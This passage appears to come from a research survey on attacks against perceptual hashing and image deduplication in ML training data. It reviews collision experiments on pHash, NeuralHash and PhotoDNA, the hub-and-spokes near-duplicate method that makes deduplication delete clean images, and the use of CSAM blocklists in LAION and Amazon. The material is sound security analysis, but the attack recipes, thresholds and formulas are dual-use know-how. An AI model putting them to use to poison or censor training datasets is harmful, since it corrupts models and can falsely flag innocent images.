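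The weakness was public knowledge before Apple announced its plan. In November 2020, two Facebook researchers, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, reported tests of both neural and hand-designed hashes in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*. They took 2,000 pairs of photos from ImageNet, a large public collection, and tried to give one photo in each pair exactly the same hash as the other. Half of the pairs were random, and half showed the same category, such as two dogs.

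With 256-bit hashes, the researchers produced exact collisions for 94% to 100% of pairs, depending on the hash. The hand-designed hashes were just as vulnerable as the neural ones. The success rate was 98.1% for pHash, 97.0% for dHash, which compares the brightness of neighbouring areas, and 100% for aHash, which compares the brightness of each area with the average. Accidental collisions can't explain these results, because at most 0.2% of random pictures shared a 256-bit hash with another picture.

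Exact collisions altered the pictures more visibly under pHash than under hashes built on ResNet, a common type of neural network. The average change, on the researchers' measure of pixel change, was 0.030 for pHash and 0.001 for the ResNet hashes. This agrees with the estimate above that pHash collisions need large changes. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer also gave visible change little weight to make success as likely as possible, so their success rates are good evidence that collisions are possible but weaker evidence that people would overlook the changes.

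The researchers also found that an attacker doesn't always need to know which hash a system uses. Hashing involves several steps, and two pictures that match after any step will match after every later one. The three hand-designed hashes all begin by shrinking the picture in a similar way, so pictures built to be the same after shrinking for one hash also matched under the other two. Collisions carried over well between neural networks of the same type, but much less well between hand-designed and neural hashes.

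After Apple's announcement, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues carried out the first systematic attack on NeuralHash in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022). They used the hashes of 20,580 dog photos as a harmless substitute for a list of abuse images. They then tried to give each of 10,000 ImageNet photos exactly the same hash as a dog photo, choosing the dog hash that was already closest. They succeeded with 90.81% of the photos.

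Choosing the closest hash helps the attacker considerably. Two random 96-bit hashes differ in about 48 bits, but the starting and target hashes differ in only 19 in the example Struppek and colleagues print, a photo of a protest march. The success rate therefore applies to an attacker who will accept any entry on a long list, and it could be lower for one who has to match a particular image.

Struppek and colleagues report pixel changes on a scale from −1 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the largest change to any value in a picture averaged about 40 levels, five times the limit for the low-fuel poison. The typical change was about 4 levels. Most of the altered pictures had some patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. When the team only tried to change a photo's hash by at least one bit, they succeeded with every photo, and the largest pixel change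 averaged less than one level.

In *Atkscopes* (USENIX Security 2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested one attack method on four well-known hashes, using 50 pairs of unrelated ImageNet photos. An attack succeeded if the altered photo's hash came within a chosen distance of its partner's. The method succeeded on every pair under pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA, and on 92% or 98% of pairs under NeuralHash, depending on how they measured visible change. It ran on ordinary processors, whereas earlier attacks on PhotoDNA had needed hours on powerful hardware for each picture.

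| Experiment | Hash | Target | What counted as a match | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer | aHash, dHash and pHash, 256 bits | One chosen photo | Identical hash | 97–100% |
| Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer | Six neural hashes, 256 bits | One chosen photo | Identical hash | 94–100% |
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash, 96 bits | Closest of 20,580 | Identical hash | 90.8% |
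| Zhang and colleagues | pHash, 64 bits | One chosen photo | Fewer than 12 bits different | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | PDQ, 256 bits | One chosen photo | Fewer than 92 bits different | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | PhotoDNA | One chosen photo | Within a distance threshold | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeuralHash, 96 bits | One chosen photo | Fewer than 17 bits different | 92–98% |

Zhang and colleagues allowed much larger distances than many dataset builders would accept. Their altered photos were an average of about 11 bits from the target under pHash and 91 under PDQ. A deduplication program with a pHash threshold of 4 would not match most of these pictures, and PDQ's developers regard only distances up to 30 as confident matches. Tight thresholds still aren't safe, because the attack stopped as soon as it reached the looser threshold, and Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer produced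 identical hashes with a longer version of pHash. A tighter threshold mainly forces the attacker to change the picture more.

Zhang and colleagues also accepted visible damage to make the attack faster and more reliable. In another test on PDQ, they cut the perceived difference by about a third without lowering the success rate, but each picture took about ten times as long, roughly three quarters of an hour instead of a few minutes.

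Recent defences have concentrated on evasion. *Double Down on Defense* describes a method that reduced the average success rate of evasion attacks on eight neural hashes from 98.6% to 11.8%, even when the attacker knew everything about the system. The paper explicitly leaves constructed collisions aside. It checks only that the method did not make unrelated, unaltered pictures match more often, so we don't know whether the method would make constructed collisions harder or easier.

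### What carries over to training data

None of these experiments involved a training dataset, but most of what they required is easier to obtain for an attack on one. Apple kept its list encrypted, so an attacker had to find out which hashes were on it. An attacker who wants to match an image in a web-scale dataset can download the image and compute its hash. The hash functions are public too. Aubin and colleagues built MONET with the public tools pHash and SSCD and published their SSCD threshold, so an attacker can check a collision on their own computer before posting the picture.

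Deduplication also acts on a single match. Apple would have ignored the first 30 or so matches in an account, but MONET's program removed an image after one. A match under either pHash or SSCD was enough for MONET, which made constructed collisions easier, whereas Apple's server-side hash had to agree with NeuralHash before anyone took action. Institutional Books required a match under both pHash and SSCD. An attacker would then need a picture that matches under both, which is more difficult because collisions carry over poorly between hand-designed and neural hashes. But both functions are public, so the attacker can include both in the search.

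A picture's appearance probably matters less in a dataset too. A picture meant to frame someone has to look innocent enough for the victim to keep it. Nobody looks at most of the pictures in a collection of 100 million, so an attacker could leave patches of colour that a phone user would notice. The pictures would still have to pass automatic filters. MONET's aesthetic filter might reject a badly damaged picture, and a filter that compares images with their captions might reject one whose content had become hard to recognise. The attacker can run many such filters in advance, since their networks are often public.

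*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that precise changes can make a harmless image match, and recommends human checks where the stakes are high. But people can't review every match. MONET's deduplication removed about 27 million images, and checking them all at five seconds per match would take about 37,000 hours, or more than 18 years of full-time work. Aubin and colleagues inspected samples instead. Sampling is a sensible way to estimate how often ordinary matches are wrong, but it would almost certainly miss a few dozen constructed collisions among millions of genuine copies.

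Download programs often resize and recompress pictures, which could undo a collision that only just succeeded. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer included resizing in their attack, so resizing alone is not a reliable defence. Compression usually changes few pHash bits, and a threshold of 4 tolerates some of these changes in constructed matches as well as genuine ones.

The evidence is weaker for SSCD than for pHash because none of the collision experiments tested SSCD. SSCD does not convert its final numbers into bits, so an attacker could use nearly the same search as Xu and colleagues, with SSCD in place of the vision encoder. The altered picture's list of numbers would only have to come within an angle of 41 degrees of the target's. Collisions with SSCD are therefore probably possible, but it is not known how visible the changes would be.

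The poisoned low-fuel photo should already match its clean original without a constructed collision. A collision would let the attacker match the photo to a picture that looks nothing like it. Under pHash, this would often fail for an arbitrary target if the poison must stay within 8 levels per pixel, because a change of 37 units per coefficient is too small. The attacker has a much better chance if they can choose among millions of targets, or if they put the collision in a separate picture with no pixel limit.

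## Planted near-duplicates that make deduplication delete clean images

When a dataset is deduplicated, whether one person's image stays in it can depend on what other people add. Suppose a car owner's photo of a low-fuel light appears on a single blog and stays in the dataset because it matches nothing else. If a stranger posts a copy elsewhere before the crawl, the deduplication program finds a pair and deletes one or both photos. The stranger doesn't need access to the blog, the dataset or the program.

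Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, used this dependency to find out whether a particular image was in a model's training set. This attack, called membership inference, matters when an image's presence is itself sensitive, as it might be in a collection of medical photos. The researchers wanted to expose a privacy leak, not to damage a model. But their method makes a deduplication program delete images, so it also suggests how someone could deliberately remove clean images from a dataset.

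### One planted copy under four rules

The attack targets a classifier, a model that assigns each picture to a category. The attacker plants a copy of the target image with a wrong label, such as the low-fuel photo labelled "check-engine light". The deduplication program compares only the pictures, so the wrong label does not prevent a match.

After training, the attacker shows the planted picture to the model. If the model confidently gives the wrong label, it trained on the planted copy, so the program found no match for that copy and the target was absent. Otherwise, the program probably deleted the copy because the target was there. The wrong label only makes the copy's influence easy to detect, so someone who just wanted the target deleted could label the copy correctly.

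Debenedetti and colleagues consider two kinds of matching and two deletion rules, which gives four cases. The table applies when the target is in the dataset and has no other copies, and when a program that keeps one image picks it at random.

| Matching | Rule | Effect of one planted, mislabelled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Delete all | The program deletes the clean image and the planted copy |
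| Exact | Keep one | Half the time, the clean image goes and the mislabelled copy stays |
| Approximate | Delete all | The program deletes both, even if the planted copy is only a near-duplicate |
| Approximate | Keep one | Half the time, the clean image goes and the mislabelled near-duplicate stays |

Keeping one image from each group of near-duplicates is therefore less likely to delete the clean image, but it can do more harm when it does, because a wrong example then replaces a correct one in the dataset.

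### Hubs and spokes

When the program keeps one image from each group of matches, a privacy attacker often learns nothing from planting a single copy of the target. If the copy stays, either the target was absent or the program randomly kept the copy instead of the target. Planting more identical copies doesn't help, because they match one another and the program reduces them to one even if the target is absent. The attacker needs several planted images that all match the target but not each other.

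The first version of *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* illustrates the idea with strings of letters. Suppose a program treats two strings as duplicates if they differ in one letter. The planted strings "XBCDE" and "AXCDE" (the spokes) each differ from the target "ABCDE" (the hub) in one letter, so both match it. They differ from each other in two letters, so the program doesn't treat them as duplicates of each other.

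For images, the program compares lists of numbers from a neural network by their cosine similarity and declares a match at a threshold $\alpha$. Scale every list to length 1 and rotate the axes so that the target's list is $h=(1,0,0,\dots)$. The attacker then aims for planted images with these lists:

$$e_1=(\alpha,\sqrt{1-\alpha^2},0,0,\dots),\qquad e_2=(\alpha,0,\sqrt{1-\alpha^2},0,\dots),$$

and so on, using a new position for each image. Every list has length 1, because $\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)=1$. For lists of length 1, cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching positions. The target and a planted image share only the first position, so their similarity is $1\cdot\alpha=\alpha$. Two planted images also share only the first position, so their similarity is $\alpha\cdot\alpha=\alpha^2$.

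At a threshold of 0.9, each planted image has a similarity of 0.9 with the target, just enough to match. Any two planted images have a similarity of 0.81, so they don't match each other. A network that outputs $d$ numbers allows up to $d-1$ such images, or 511 for the version of SSCD used in MONET.

The lists don't have to be exact. If the parts that point away from the target are not quite at right angles to each other, the planted images become more similar, but at $\alpha=0.9$ their similarity stays below the threshold as long as those parts are more than about 62 degrees apart. Debenedetti and colleagues turned each list into an image with the kind of search that produces constructed collisions, adjusting the pixels over 1,000 steps to bring the network's output close to the list.

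The same pattern should work against pHash. With a match threshold of 4 bits, each planted photo's hash could differ from the target's in its own set of four bits, with no overlap between sets. Each planted photo would then be 4 bits from the target and 8 bits from every other planted photo.

### Three planted images

Suppose the attacker plants three spokes around the low-fuel photo. If the photo is absent, the spokes don't match each other, and the program keeps all three. If the photo is present, it matches all three, and which images are deleted depends on how the program handles matches.

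An attacker can plant three images that each match a clean photo but don't match each other. A deduplication program that merges chains of matches puts all four images in one group. If it keeps one at random, the clean photo has a one in four chance of staying.

A program that works through the matches one image at a time can give a different result. idealo's *Finding duplicates*, the documentation for the popular open-source library imagededup, gives an example in which image 2 matches images 1 and 3, but images 1 and 3 don't match each other. The program keeps image 1 and marks image 2 for removal. It then skips image 2's other matches, so image 3 stays too. The documentation advises caution with this function because keeping only image 2 would be equally valid.

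| Rule | Clean photo absent | Clean photo present |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all matching images | Three planted images stay | No image stays |
| Merge chains and keep one at random | Three planted images stay | One of the four stays |
| Remove matches one image at a time | Three planted images stay | Only the clean photo stays if the program reads it first; otherwise all three planted images stay |

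If the reading order is random, removing matches one at a time deletes the clean photo three times out of four, as often as merging chains does. But merging chains leaves at most one planted image, while one-at-a-time removal usually leaves all three. A poisoner would prefer that all three remain, but a privacy attacker would not, because they also remain when the clean photo is absent.

Debenedetti and colleagues report that only one image remained after deduplication when the target was present. This result is consistent with a program that merges chains of near-duplicates, or with one that reads the target first.

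### The experiment

The researchers tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. They chose 250 training images as targets and made between one and eight exact copies or near-duplicates of each. They then drew a random half of the original training set, so each target had a 50% chance of being included, and added the planted images. For approximate matching, they used imagededup's default settings, which compare the outputs of MobileNetV3, a small neural network, with a similarity threshold of 0.9.

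The team also put a checkerboard pattern in one corner of the near-duplicates, which made them easier for the model to memorise. To interpret the model's answers, they trained other models with and without the planted images and recorded how confidently each one gave the planted label.

The table shows the true-positive rate, which is the share of targets in the training set that the attack identified as present. The researchers set the attack to mistake only 0.01% of absent targets for present ones.

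| Deduplication | No planted images | With planted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 6.3% (eight copies) |
| Exact or approximate, delete all | 2.7% | 98.0% (one copy) |
| Exact, keep one | 2.7% | 40.9% (one copy) |
| Approximate, keep one | 2.9% | 90.4% (eight near-duplicates) |

The 6.3% comes from Truth Serum, an earlier attack that also plants mislabelled copies but does not rely on deduplication. The 40.9% is close to what we would expect from the coin toss. When the target is present, the program deletes the planted copy only half the time, so the attack can reliably identify at most about half of the targets. Eight near-duplicates in the hub-and-spokes pattern avoid this limit because the program deletes at least seven of them when the target is present.

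In a second experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-duplicates around a single target image and compared the dataset with and without the target. The two versions differed by one image before deduplication and by 256 after it.

This matters for differentially private training, which adds noise to limit how much any one example can affect the model. The limit is written $\varepsilon$, and a smaller value means stronger protection. When the training method guaranteed an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the measured value for the whole system was at least 7.5. Roughly speaking, one example can change the odds of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, so the maximum factor rose from about 2.7 to at least 1,800. The training method worked correctly, but its guarantee covered only the dataset it received after deduplication.

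### If the attacker guesses the threshold wrongly

An attacker who builds spokes for a guessed threshold succeeds if the real one is low enough for the spokes to match the target but too high for them to match each other:

$$\alpha_{\text{guess}}^2<\alpha_{\text{real}}\le\alpha_{\text{guess}}.$$

A guess of 0.9 therefore works for real thresholds above 0.81 and up to 0.9. In practice, the attack also worked when the real threshold was slightly above the guess. When the guess was off by up to 2% in either direction, an average of six planted images remained after deduplication if the target was absent, and only one image remained if it was present. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that choosing the threshold at random would not stop the attack.

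They also expect thresholds used in practice to stay above 0.8, because lower ones would produce too many false matches. That depends on the network, since MONET used a threshold of 0.75 for SSCD.

An attacker who knows nothing about the program can plant one exact copy. It matches under all four rules, although the attacker identifies fewer targets with it when the program keeps one image. If a developer uses the same settings for several datasets, the attacker can also plant test images with different degrees of similarity and learn the threshold by seeing which ones the program keeps.

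### What follows for poisoning

The experiment measured how well an attacker could detect the target. Debenedetti and colleagues did not report how often the clean image survived when the program kept one of the near-duplicates, or whether losing it made the model worse. Some consequences for poisoning follow directly from the deletion rules, but nobody has tested them as an attack.

A poisoner can get a clean image deleted more easily than they can detect one, because they don't need to tell afterwards whether the target was present. Extra identical copies therefore become useful again. If the program keeps one matching image at random, planting eight identical copies leaves the clean image a one in nine chance of being kept. If the program deletes all matching images, one planted copy is enough. That copy is deleted too, so only a record of deleted images would show what happened.

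If deduplication deletes every image that has a match, planted near-duplicates mainly endanger images that appear only once, because images with ordinary copies would be deleted anyway. Images that appear only once are still most of the pictures in a collection like Institutional Books.

Few dataset builders delete every copy in a group of near-duplicates, but a later filter can delete the one they keep. An attacker targeting a pipeline like MONET's could post a slightly larger, watermarked copy of a clean photo. The SSCD round would probably keep the larger copy and delete the clean photo, and the watermark filter would then delete the planted copy. The attack would fail if the clean photo had an even larger copy, or if pHash matched the pair first and used a different rule for which image to keep.

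A single planted image can also match many clean images and make deduplication delete them all. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) describes a set of points that are too far apart to match each other but all close enough to match one further point. Deduplication leaves the set unchanged unless that point is added, in which case it deletes all the original points.

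For cosine similarity, suppose $n$ clean images each have similarity $s$ with one another. The list of numbers at their centre has a similarity with each of them of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)s}{n}}.$$

Ten photos from one series might each have an SSCD similarity of 0.6 to the others, so none would match at a threshold of 0.75. But an attacker's picture with an embedding at the centre of theirs would have a similarity of 0.8 to all ten. If that picture had the highest resolution, a program like MONET's would keep it and delete the ten clean photos. A cap of five images per group would limit the loss to four clean photos.

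Hu and colleagues consider such arrangements unusual in real data. An attacker can't rearrange other people's photos, but they can search a public collection for suitable sets. Making the central picture may be harder, because the attacker would have to construct an SSCD collision.

Hu and colleagues analyse a deduplication rule that keeps the image at the centre of each well-separated group. This would protect a clean photo surrounded by planted near-duplicates, but if a planted image were at the centre, the rule would keep it and delete the clean photos around it. They prove that adding one image can affect no more images than the largest such group contains, so the risk is small if all groups are small.

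The closest measurement of someone suppressing clean data comes from federated learning, in which participants train a shared model by sending updates instead of images. Debenedetti and colleagues tested FoolsGold, a poisoning defence that reduces the weight of participants whose updates look alike, because they may be one attacker using several accounts. Five honest participants each had 90 photos of faces, mostly of one person. The attacker joined with 50 different photos of the person who appeared most often in one participant's set. When that participant took part, FoolsGold reduced the weight of both the participant and the attacker so far that neither had much effect on the model.

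### Why deduplicate at all?

Some obvious remedies don't solve the problem. Discarding identical pictures with conflicting labels would delete the clean image along with the mislabelled one. Training on a random sample of the data may defeat a privacy attack that relies on one copy, but Debenedetti and colleagues expect it to weaken an attack with several near-duplicates only slightly. Sampling also would not restore clean images that deduplication had already deleted.

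The researchers still recommend deduplication. They point out that models memorise repeated images, and that differentially private training protects poorly against leaks when the data contains many copies of the same example. They consider these risks worse than the ones their attack creates, and call for deduplication methods that avoid both. A builder who stops deduplicating also lets an attacker repeat one poisoned photo as often as they like.

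### What deleting images could do to a model

Other research shows that removing well-chosen training examples can change a model's answers. In *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021) assumed an attacker who could delete examples directly but not add or alter any. The attacker wanted the model to put one chosen test picture in a particular wrong category.

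In the CIFAR-10 test, the models learned from 2,500 pictures, and the attacker could remove at most 50. The attacker deleted the pictures most similar to the test picture, except those in the wrong category the attacker wanted the model to choose. This succeeded in 14% to 25% of trials, depending on the model, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The attack was much stronger when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and the task was simpler. Removing 20 of 400 handwritten digits made one small neural network misread the chosen digit every time.

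*Datamodels* (2022) offers a way to choose which images to delete. It gives every training image a weight for a particular test picture, and the sum of the removed images' weights predicts how the model's output will change. The researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 CIFAR-10 images and retrained, and the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96. Estimating the weights requires training many models, which would take a lot of compute for a large vision-language model.

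Barash and colleagues assumed an attacker who could delete training data, and planted duplicates could give an outsider that ability. If deduplication deletes every image in a matching pair, an attacker could remove 50 unique images by planting 50 copies, about as many images as Xu and colleagues needed for the warning-light attack. The attacker could combine this with the warning-light attack by deleting correctly captioned photos of check-engine lights, which would leave fewer examples to contradict the poisoned low-fuel photos. It is unknown whether this would strengthen the poison. On the web, it could also take far more than 50 deletions, because other photos of the same symbol would remain.

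No published study appears to have tested whether an attacker can lower a model's quality by making deduplication delete clean images. Later work has stayed close to the original privacy question or has caused deletion in a different way. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *Curation Leaks*, studied programs that choose public training images by comparing them with a private collection. They planted images that the program would select only if a particular private image was in that collection, then looked for traces of the planted images in the trained model. *Data Duplication* (2025) describes an attacker who adds near-duplicates designed to get past deduplication, then damages the model by asking its operator to make it forget them.

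## Blocklists and allowlists of images

A list check compares each image in a dataset with hashes prepared beforehand, whereas deduplication compares the images with one another. The result of a list check therefore depends on who chose the entries and which kind of hash they used. The best-documented lists are those of child abuse images. Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022) explain in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* that police forces and other agencies send illegal images to a curator, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. The curator checks that each image belongs on the list, computes its hash, and gives companies only the hashes, because companies are not allowed to store the images.

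A company then flags a picture $x$ if its hash $H(x)$ is within the match threshold $t$ of at least one hash $c$ on the list $C$:

$$\min_{c\in C} D\bigl(H(x),c\bigr)\le t.$$

With a cryptographic hash, $t$ is zero. A blocklist removes the pictures that pass this test, and an allowlist keeps them.

### How LAION-5B became Re-LAION-5B

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for known images of child sexual abuse. He combined PhotoDNA, cryptographic hashes, searches for similar images and machine-learning classifiers.

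Thiel described the procedure in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). Microsoft offers PhotoDNA as an online service that fetches the picture at a given web address and checks it against lists of known abuse images. By default it accepts about five requests a second, so checking all 5.85 billion entries would take 37 years. Thiel therefore started with the images that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be explicit. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which may legally view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then searched the dataset for entries with features similar to those of the confirmed images, which gave hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. A classifier searched for abuse images that were not on any list. Finally, Thiel compared the exact hashes in the dataset's metadata with a list from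 NCMEC.

The search found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. LAION (2023) announced on 19 December that it was taking its datasets offline.

LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had obtained lists from C3P, Thiel and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that tracks abuse material. The table shows how many dataset entries LAION reported as matching each list.

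| Supplier | Hashes supplied | Matching entries |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million MD5 hashes of images | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million MD5 hashes of images, plus hashes of web addresses | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 SHA hashes of images | 1,714 |
| All lists, counting each entry once | | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links, or 0.000038% of the dataset. It did not have to open any of them, because it had already computed hashes of the images in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues warned about poisoning. The hashes were a defence against swapped images, but they also let LAION search the dataset for known bad files. If someone discovers a poisoned photo, a dataset builder could look up its hash and find every address that served exactly that file.

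LAION used only cryptographic image hashes, so a re-saved copy of a listed image would not have matched. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to known abuse images, since many of those links probably no longer work. The bound covers only exact copies of the listed files. Thiel's list contained 3,114 hashes, but only 1,714 dataset entries matched it. LAION does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that some files changed between early 2023, when LAION hashed them, and Thiel's search that autumn.

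Perceptual matching would have found more copies, and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends checking future datasets with tools such as PhotoDNA. But LAION had no perceptual hashes of its images. Hashing 5.5 billion pictures would take only about 8,000 core-hours at the speed Kazempourradi and colleagues measured for pHash. Getting the pictures would be harder, because someone would have to download them all again, and Thiel found that about 30% of the addresses checked were already dead.

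LAION had a second filter that could catch some re-saved abuse images. It removed about 65 million entries that its classifier rated as very likely to be unsafe and that also had suspicious words in their captions. The classifier gave the same rating to nearly all the entries that matched the hash lists. Such a filter would not catch the poisoned low-fuel photo, which looks like an ordinary picture of a dashboard and has an accurate caption.

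The large number of removals also makes it harder for anyone to find abuse images by comparing the cleaned dataset with the old version. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 matches, the missing links would have formed a directory of abuse images. Instead, those links are mixed in with tens of millions of others.

### Removing a million images to catch four thousand

Amazon also checks its training data against a list, but with much looser matching. In 2025 it scanned billions of items from the public web, removed 1,098,047 possible abuse images and videos before training its models, and reported all of them to NCMEC. Amazon later had people review the matches and found that only 4,376 were abuse material. The other 99.6% were false matches, and Amazon withdrew those reports, as it confirmed in a letter to the US Senate (Amazon, 2026).

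An Amazon spokesperson said the company deliberately chose an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). This removed very little of the training data. Even if "billions" means only two billion, Amazon removed about one item in 1,800. The burden on NCMEC was much greater. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* says that NCMEC received neither the files nor their hashes, so it could not find the errors itself.

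A dataset builder could use a similarly loose threshold for poisoned images if matches only lead to images being deleted. But the number of matches would then be a very poor estimate of how many images in the dataset were poisoned. Amazon could correct its count because reviewers can see whether a picture shows abuse, but reviewers comparing two nearly identical photos of a low-fuel light usually couldn't tell which one was poisoned.

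### A list of known poisons

There appears to be no public list of poisoned training images comparable to the lists of abuse images, so this example is hypothetical. Researchers discover the poisoned low-fuel photo and add its hash to a blocklist. Other builders instead use an allowlist that includes the clean original as a trusted image. The table shows what should happen to six files under each kind of list, assuming pHash matches the poisoned photo to its original.

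| File | SHA-256 blocklist | pHash blocklist | SHA-256 allowlist | pHash allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned photo | Removed | Removed | Rejected | Accepted |
| The poisoned photo, re-saved | Stays | Removed | Rejected | Accepted |
| A new poison made from the same original | Stays | Removed | Rejected | Accepted |
| The clean original | Stays | Removed | Accepted | Accepted |
| The clean original, re-saved | Stays | Removed | Rejected | Accepted |
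| A poison made from a different photo | Stays | Stays | Rejected | Rejected |

The SHA-256 blocklist never removes a clean image by mistake, but it is easy to evade, even unintentionally. Any website that compresses uploaded pictures changes their hashes. Compression may weaken the poison, but whatever remains gets past the list.

The pHash blocklist catches re-saved poisons and new poisons that the attacker makes from the same photo, but it also deletes the clean original and all its copies. A tighter threshold would not help much, because the clean and poisoned photos may have identical hashes. If researchers list 50 poisoned photos, and the dataset contains nine clean copies of each original, the program deletes the 50 poisoned images and about 450 clean ones. This loss is trivial for a dataset of 100 million images, but it matters more if the clean picture is hard to replace, as with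 the official version of a warning symbol or a widely used portrait.

A builder who has the clean original can add an exception for its SHA-256 hash. The program then removes every other file that looks like the low-fuel photo, including re-saved clean copies, which are only repeats. This is the best of the simple arrangements, although someone must find the original and establish that it is clean.

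Neither kind of blocklist stops a poison made from a different photo. This matters more for a list of poisons than for a list of abuse images, because people repost the same abuse images for years and a list of old ones keeps finding copies. LAION noted that about a thousand links to known abuse images still worked more than a year after it had assembled the dataset. A poisoner doesn't need to reuse an image, since Xu and colleagues' program made a new one in 86 seconds. If the list is public, the poisoner can also look up which of their images researchers have found and replace only those.

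### Allowlists

An exact allowlist rejects every poison in the table, but also every picture nobody has approved, so it suits a fixed collection better than a new crawl. LAION recommends using its hashes this way, so that only files it saw in early 2023 can enter a training set built from Re-LAION-5B.

Aubin and colleagues used Re-LAION-5B as an allowlist when they built MONET. They kept an image from the English part of LAION-5B only if the safer of the two Re-LAION versions also included it, which removed 1.29 million images. Such a check shows that LAION kept the entry, but a builder must also compare the file's hash to confirm that the URL still serves the same image.

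LAION checked its images for abuse material and privacy problems but not for poison, so this allowlist could include a poisoned photo posted before the original crawl. An image on an allowlist is "known and good" only in the sense that it passed the maintainers' tests.

A perceptual allowlist is much less safe. It accepts a poisoned copy of a listed photo because the two match, and the attacker can choose an original that is on the list. If the builder lets listed images skip later checks, the allowlist helps the attacker. The builder can reasonably use a perceptual match with a trusted image to confirm what a picture shows, but the match should not exempt the file from those checks.

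### Accidental matches and missed copies

The examples so far assume that only pictures that look alike have matching hashes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested how often this fails for unaltered photos. They hashed the 202,599 celebrity photos from their PhotoDNA test and the same number of pictures without people. For NeuralHash, they looked for different-looking pictures with identical hashes.

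They found 12 such collisions among the faces and none among the pictures without people. The first collision appeared after about $2^{16}$ hashes (roughly 70,000), whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need about $2^{48}$ (280 trillion).

Faces collide more often because they resemble one another in ways the hash records. In an ideal hash, each bit is 1 for half of all pictures. If bit $i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$, two pictures agree on that bit with probability $p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2$. This equals 0.5 for a balanced bit but 0.68 for a bit that is 1 in 80% of pictures. If the bits were independent, the chance that two whole hashes agree would be

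$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{96}\bigl(p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2\bigr).$$

In the hashes of faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, while no bits were this unbalanced in the hashes of pictures without people. This imbalance alone would reduce the number of hashes expected before the first collision from $2^{48}$ to about $2^{43.5}$, still far more than the researchers needed. The rest of the gap arises because the bits are not independent. When one bit of a face's hash is 1, certain others are more likely to be 1, so the hash carries much less than 96 bits of information.

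Blurring made collisions more common. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 270 among heavily blurred versions of the same photos, with the first after about 3,000 hashes. Dashboard photos share a layout, so they might also collide more often than randomly chosen pictures, but nobody appears to have measured this.

The researchers also found that NeuralHash missed about two thirds of the expected matches. Of at least 4,629 photos that should have matched another photo in the set, it gave only 1,559 an identical hash. As with the PhotoDNA results, pairs that merely show one person in similar poses probably inflate the miss rate. Counting hashes that differ by a few bits as matches would reduce the misses but produce more false matches.

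PhotoDNA missed fewer copies, 24.1% at a threshold of 150 and 17.8% at 175, because its hashes only need to be close to count as a match. It produced one false match at 150, after about 131,000 hashes, and 32 at 175, the first after about 25,000. Earlier research had reported no false matches at distances below 200, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one at 144.

Roboflow (2021) published two exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, meaning pairs of unaltered pictures with the same hash. Both came from ImageNet. One paired a nail with a ski, and the other paired a hatchet with a nematode worm. The 2026 study claims to be the first to demonstrate such collisions, but its new contributions are evidence that they are far more common among faces and the measurements for PhotoDNA.

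Roboflow co-founder Brad Dwyer hashed 1.43 million pictures and set aside identical files. Of the 595 remaining matches, all but two were copies with changes such as a different size or watermark. The pictures in both false matches had plain backgrounds, like many of the unrelated pictures that pHash matched in MONET.

### From one test to a large dataset

The number of accidental matches depends on how many pairs of pictures a program compares. The 202,599 face photos form about 20.5 billion pairs, so 12 collisions mean one false match in every 1.7 billion pairs. If a dataset contains $N$ images, a blocklist contains $M$ entries, and a pair of different pictures matches with probability $p$, the expected number of false matches is

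$$N\,M\,p.$$

Checking 100 million images against a blocklist of one million entries involves $NM = 10^{14}$ pairs. At its false-match rate for faces, NeuralHash would produce about 58,000 false matches. The table applies the same calculation to the other results.

| Hash and pictures tested | False matches found | Pairs per false match | Expected false matches for 100 million images and a million list entries |
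|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, ImageNet | 2 | 512 billion | about 200 |
| PhotoDNA at 150, faces | 1 | 20.5 billion | about 4,900 |
| NeuralHash, faces | 12 | 1.7 billion | about 58,000 |
| PhotoDNA at 175, faces | 32 | 640 million | about 160,000 |

This calculation assumes that the images in the dataset and on the list resemble those in the test, and that the rate stays the same in a much larger collection. The face figures are therefore too high for a mixed dataset. If a tenth of the dataset's images and a tenth of the list's entries are faces, only one pair in a hundred consists of two faces, so the 58,000 false matches would fall to about 600, plus a smaller number from other pairs. The figures based on one or two observed matches are also very uncertain.

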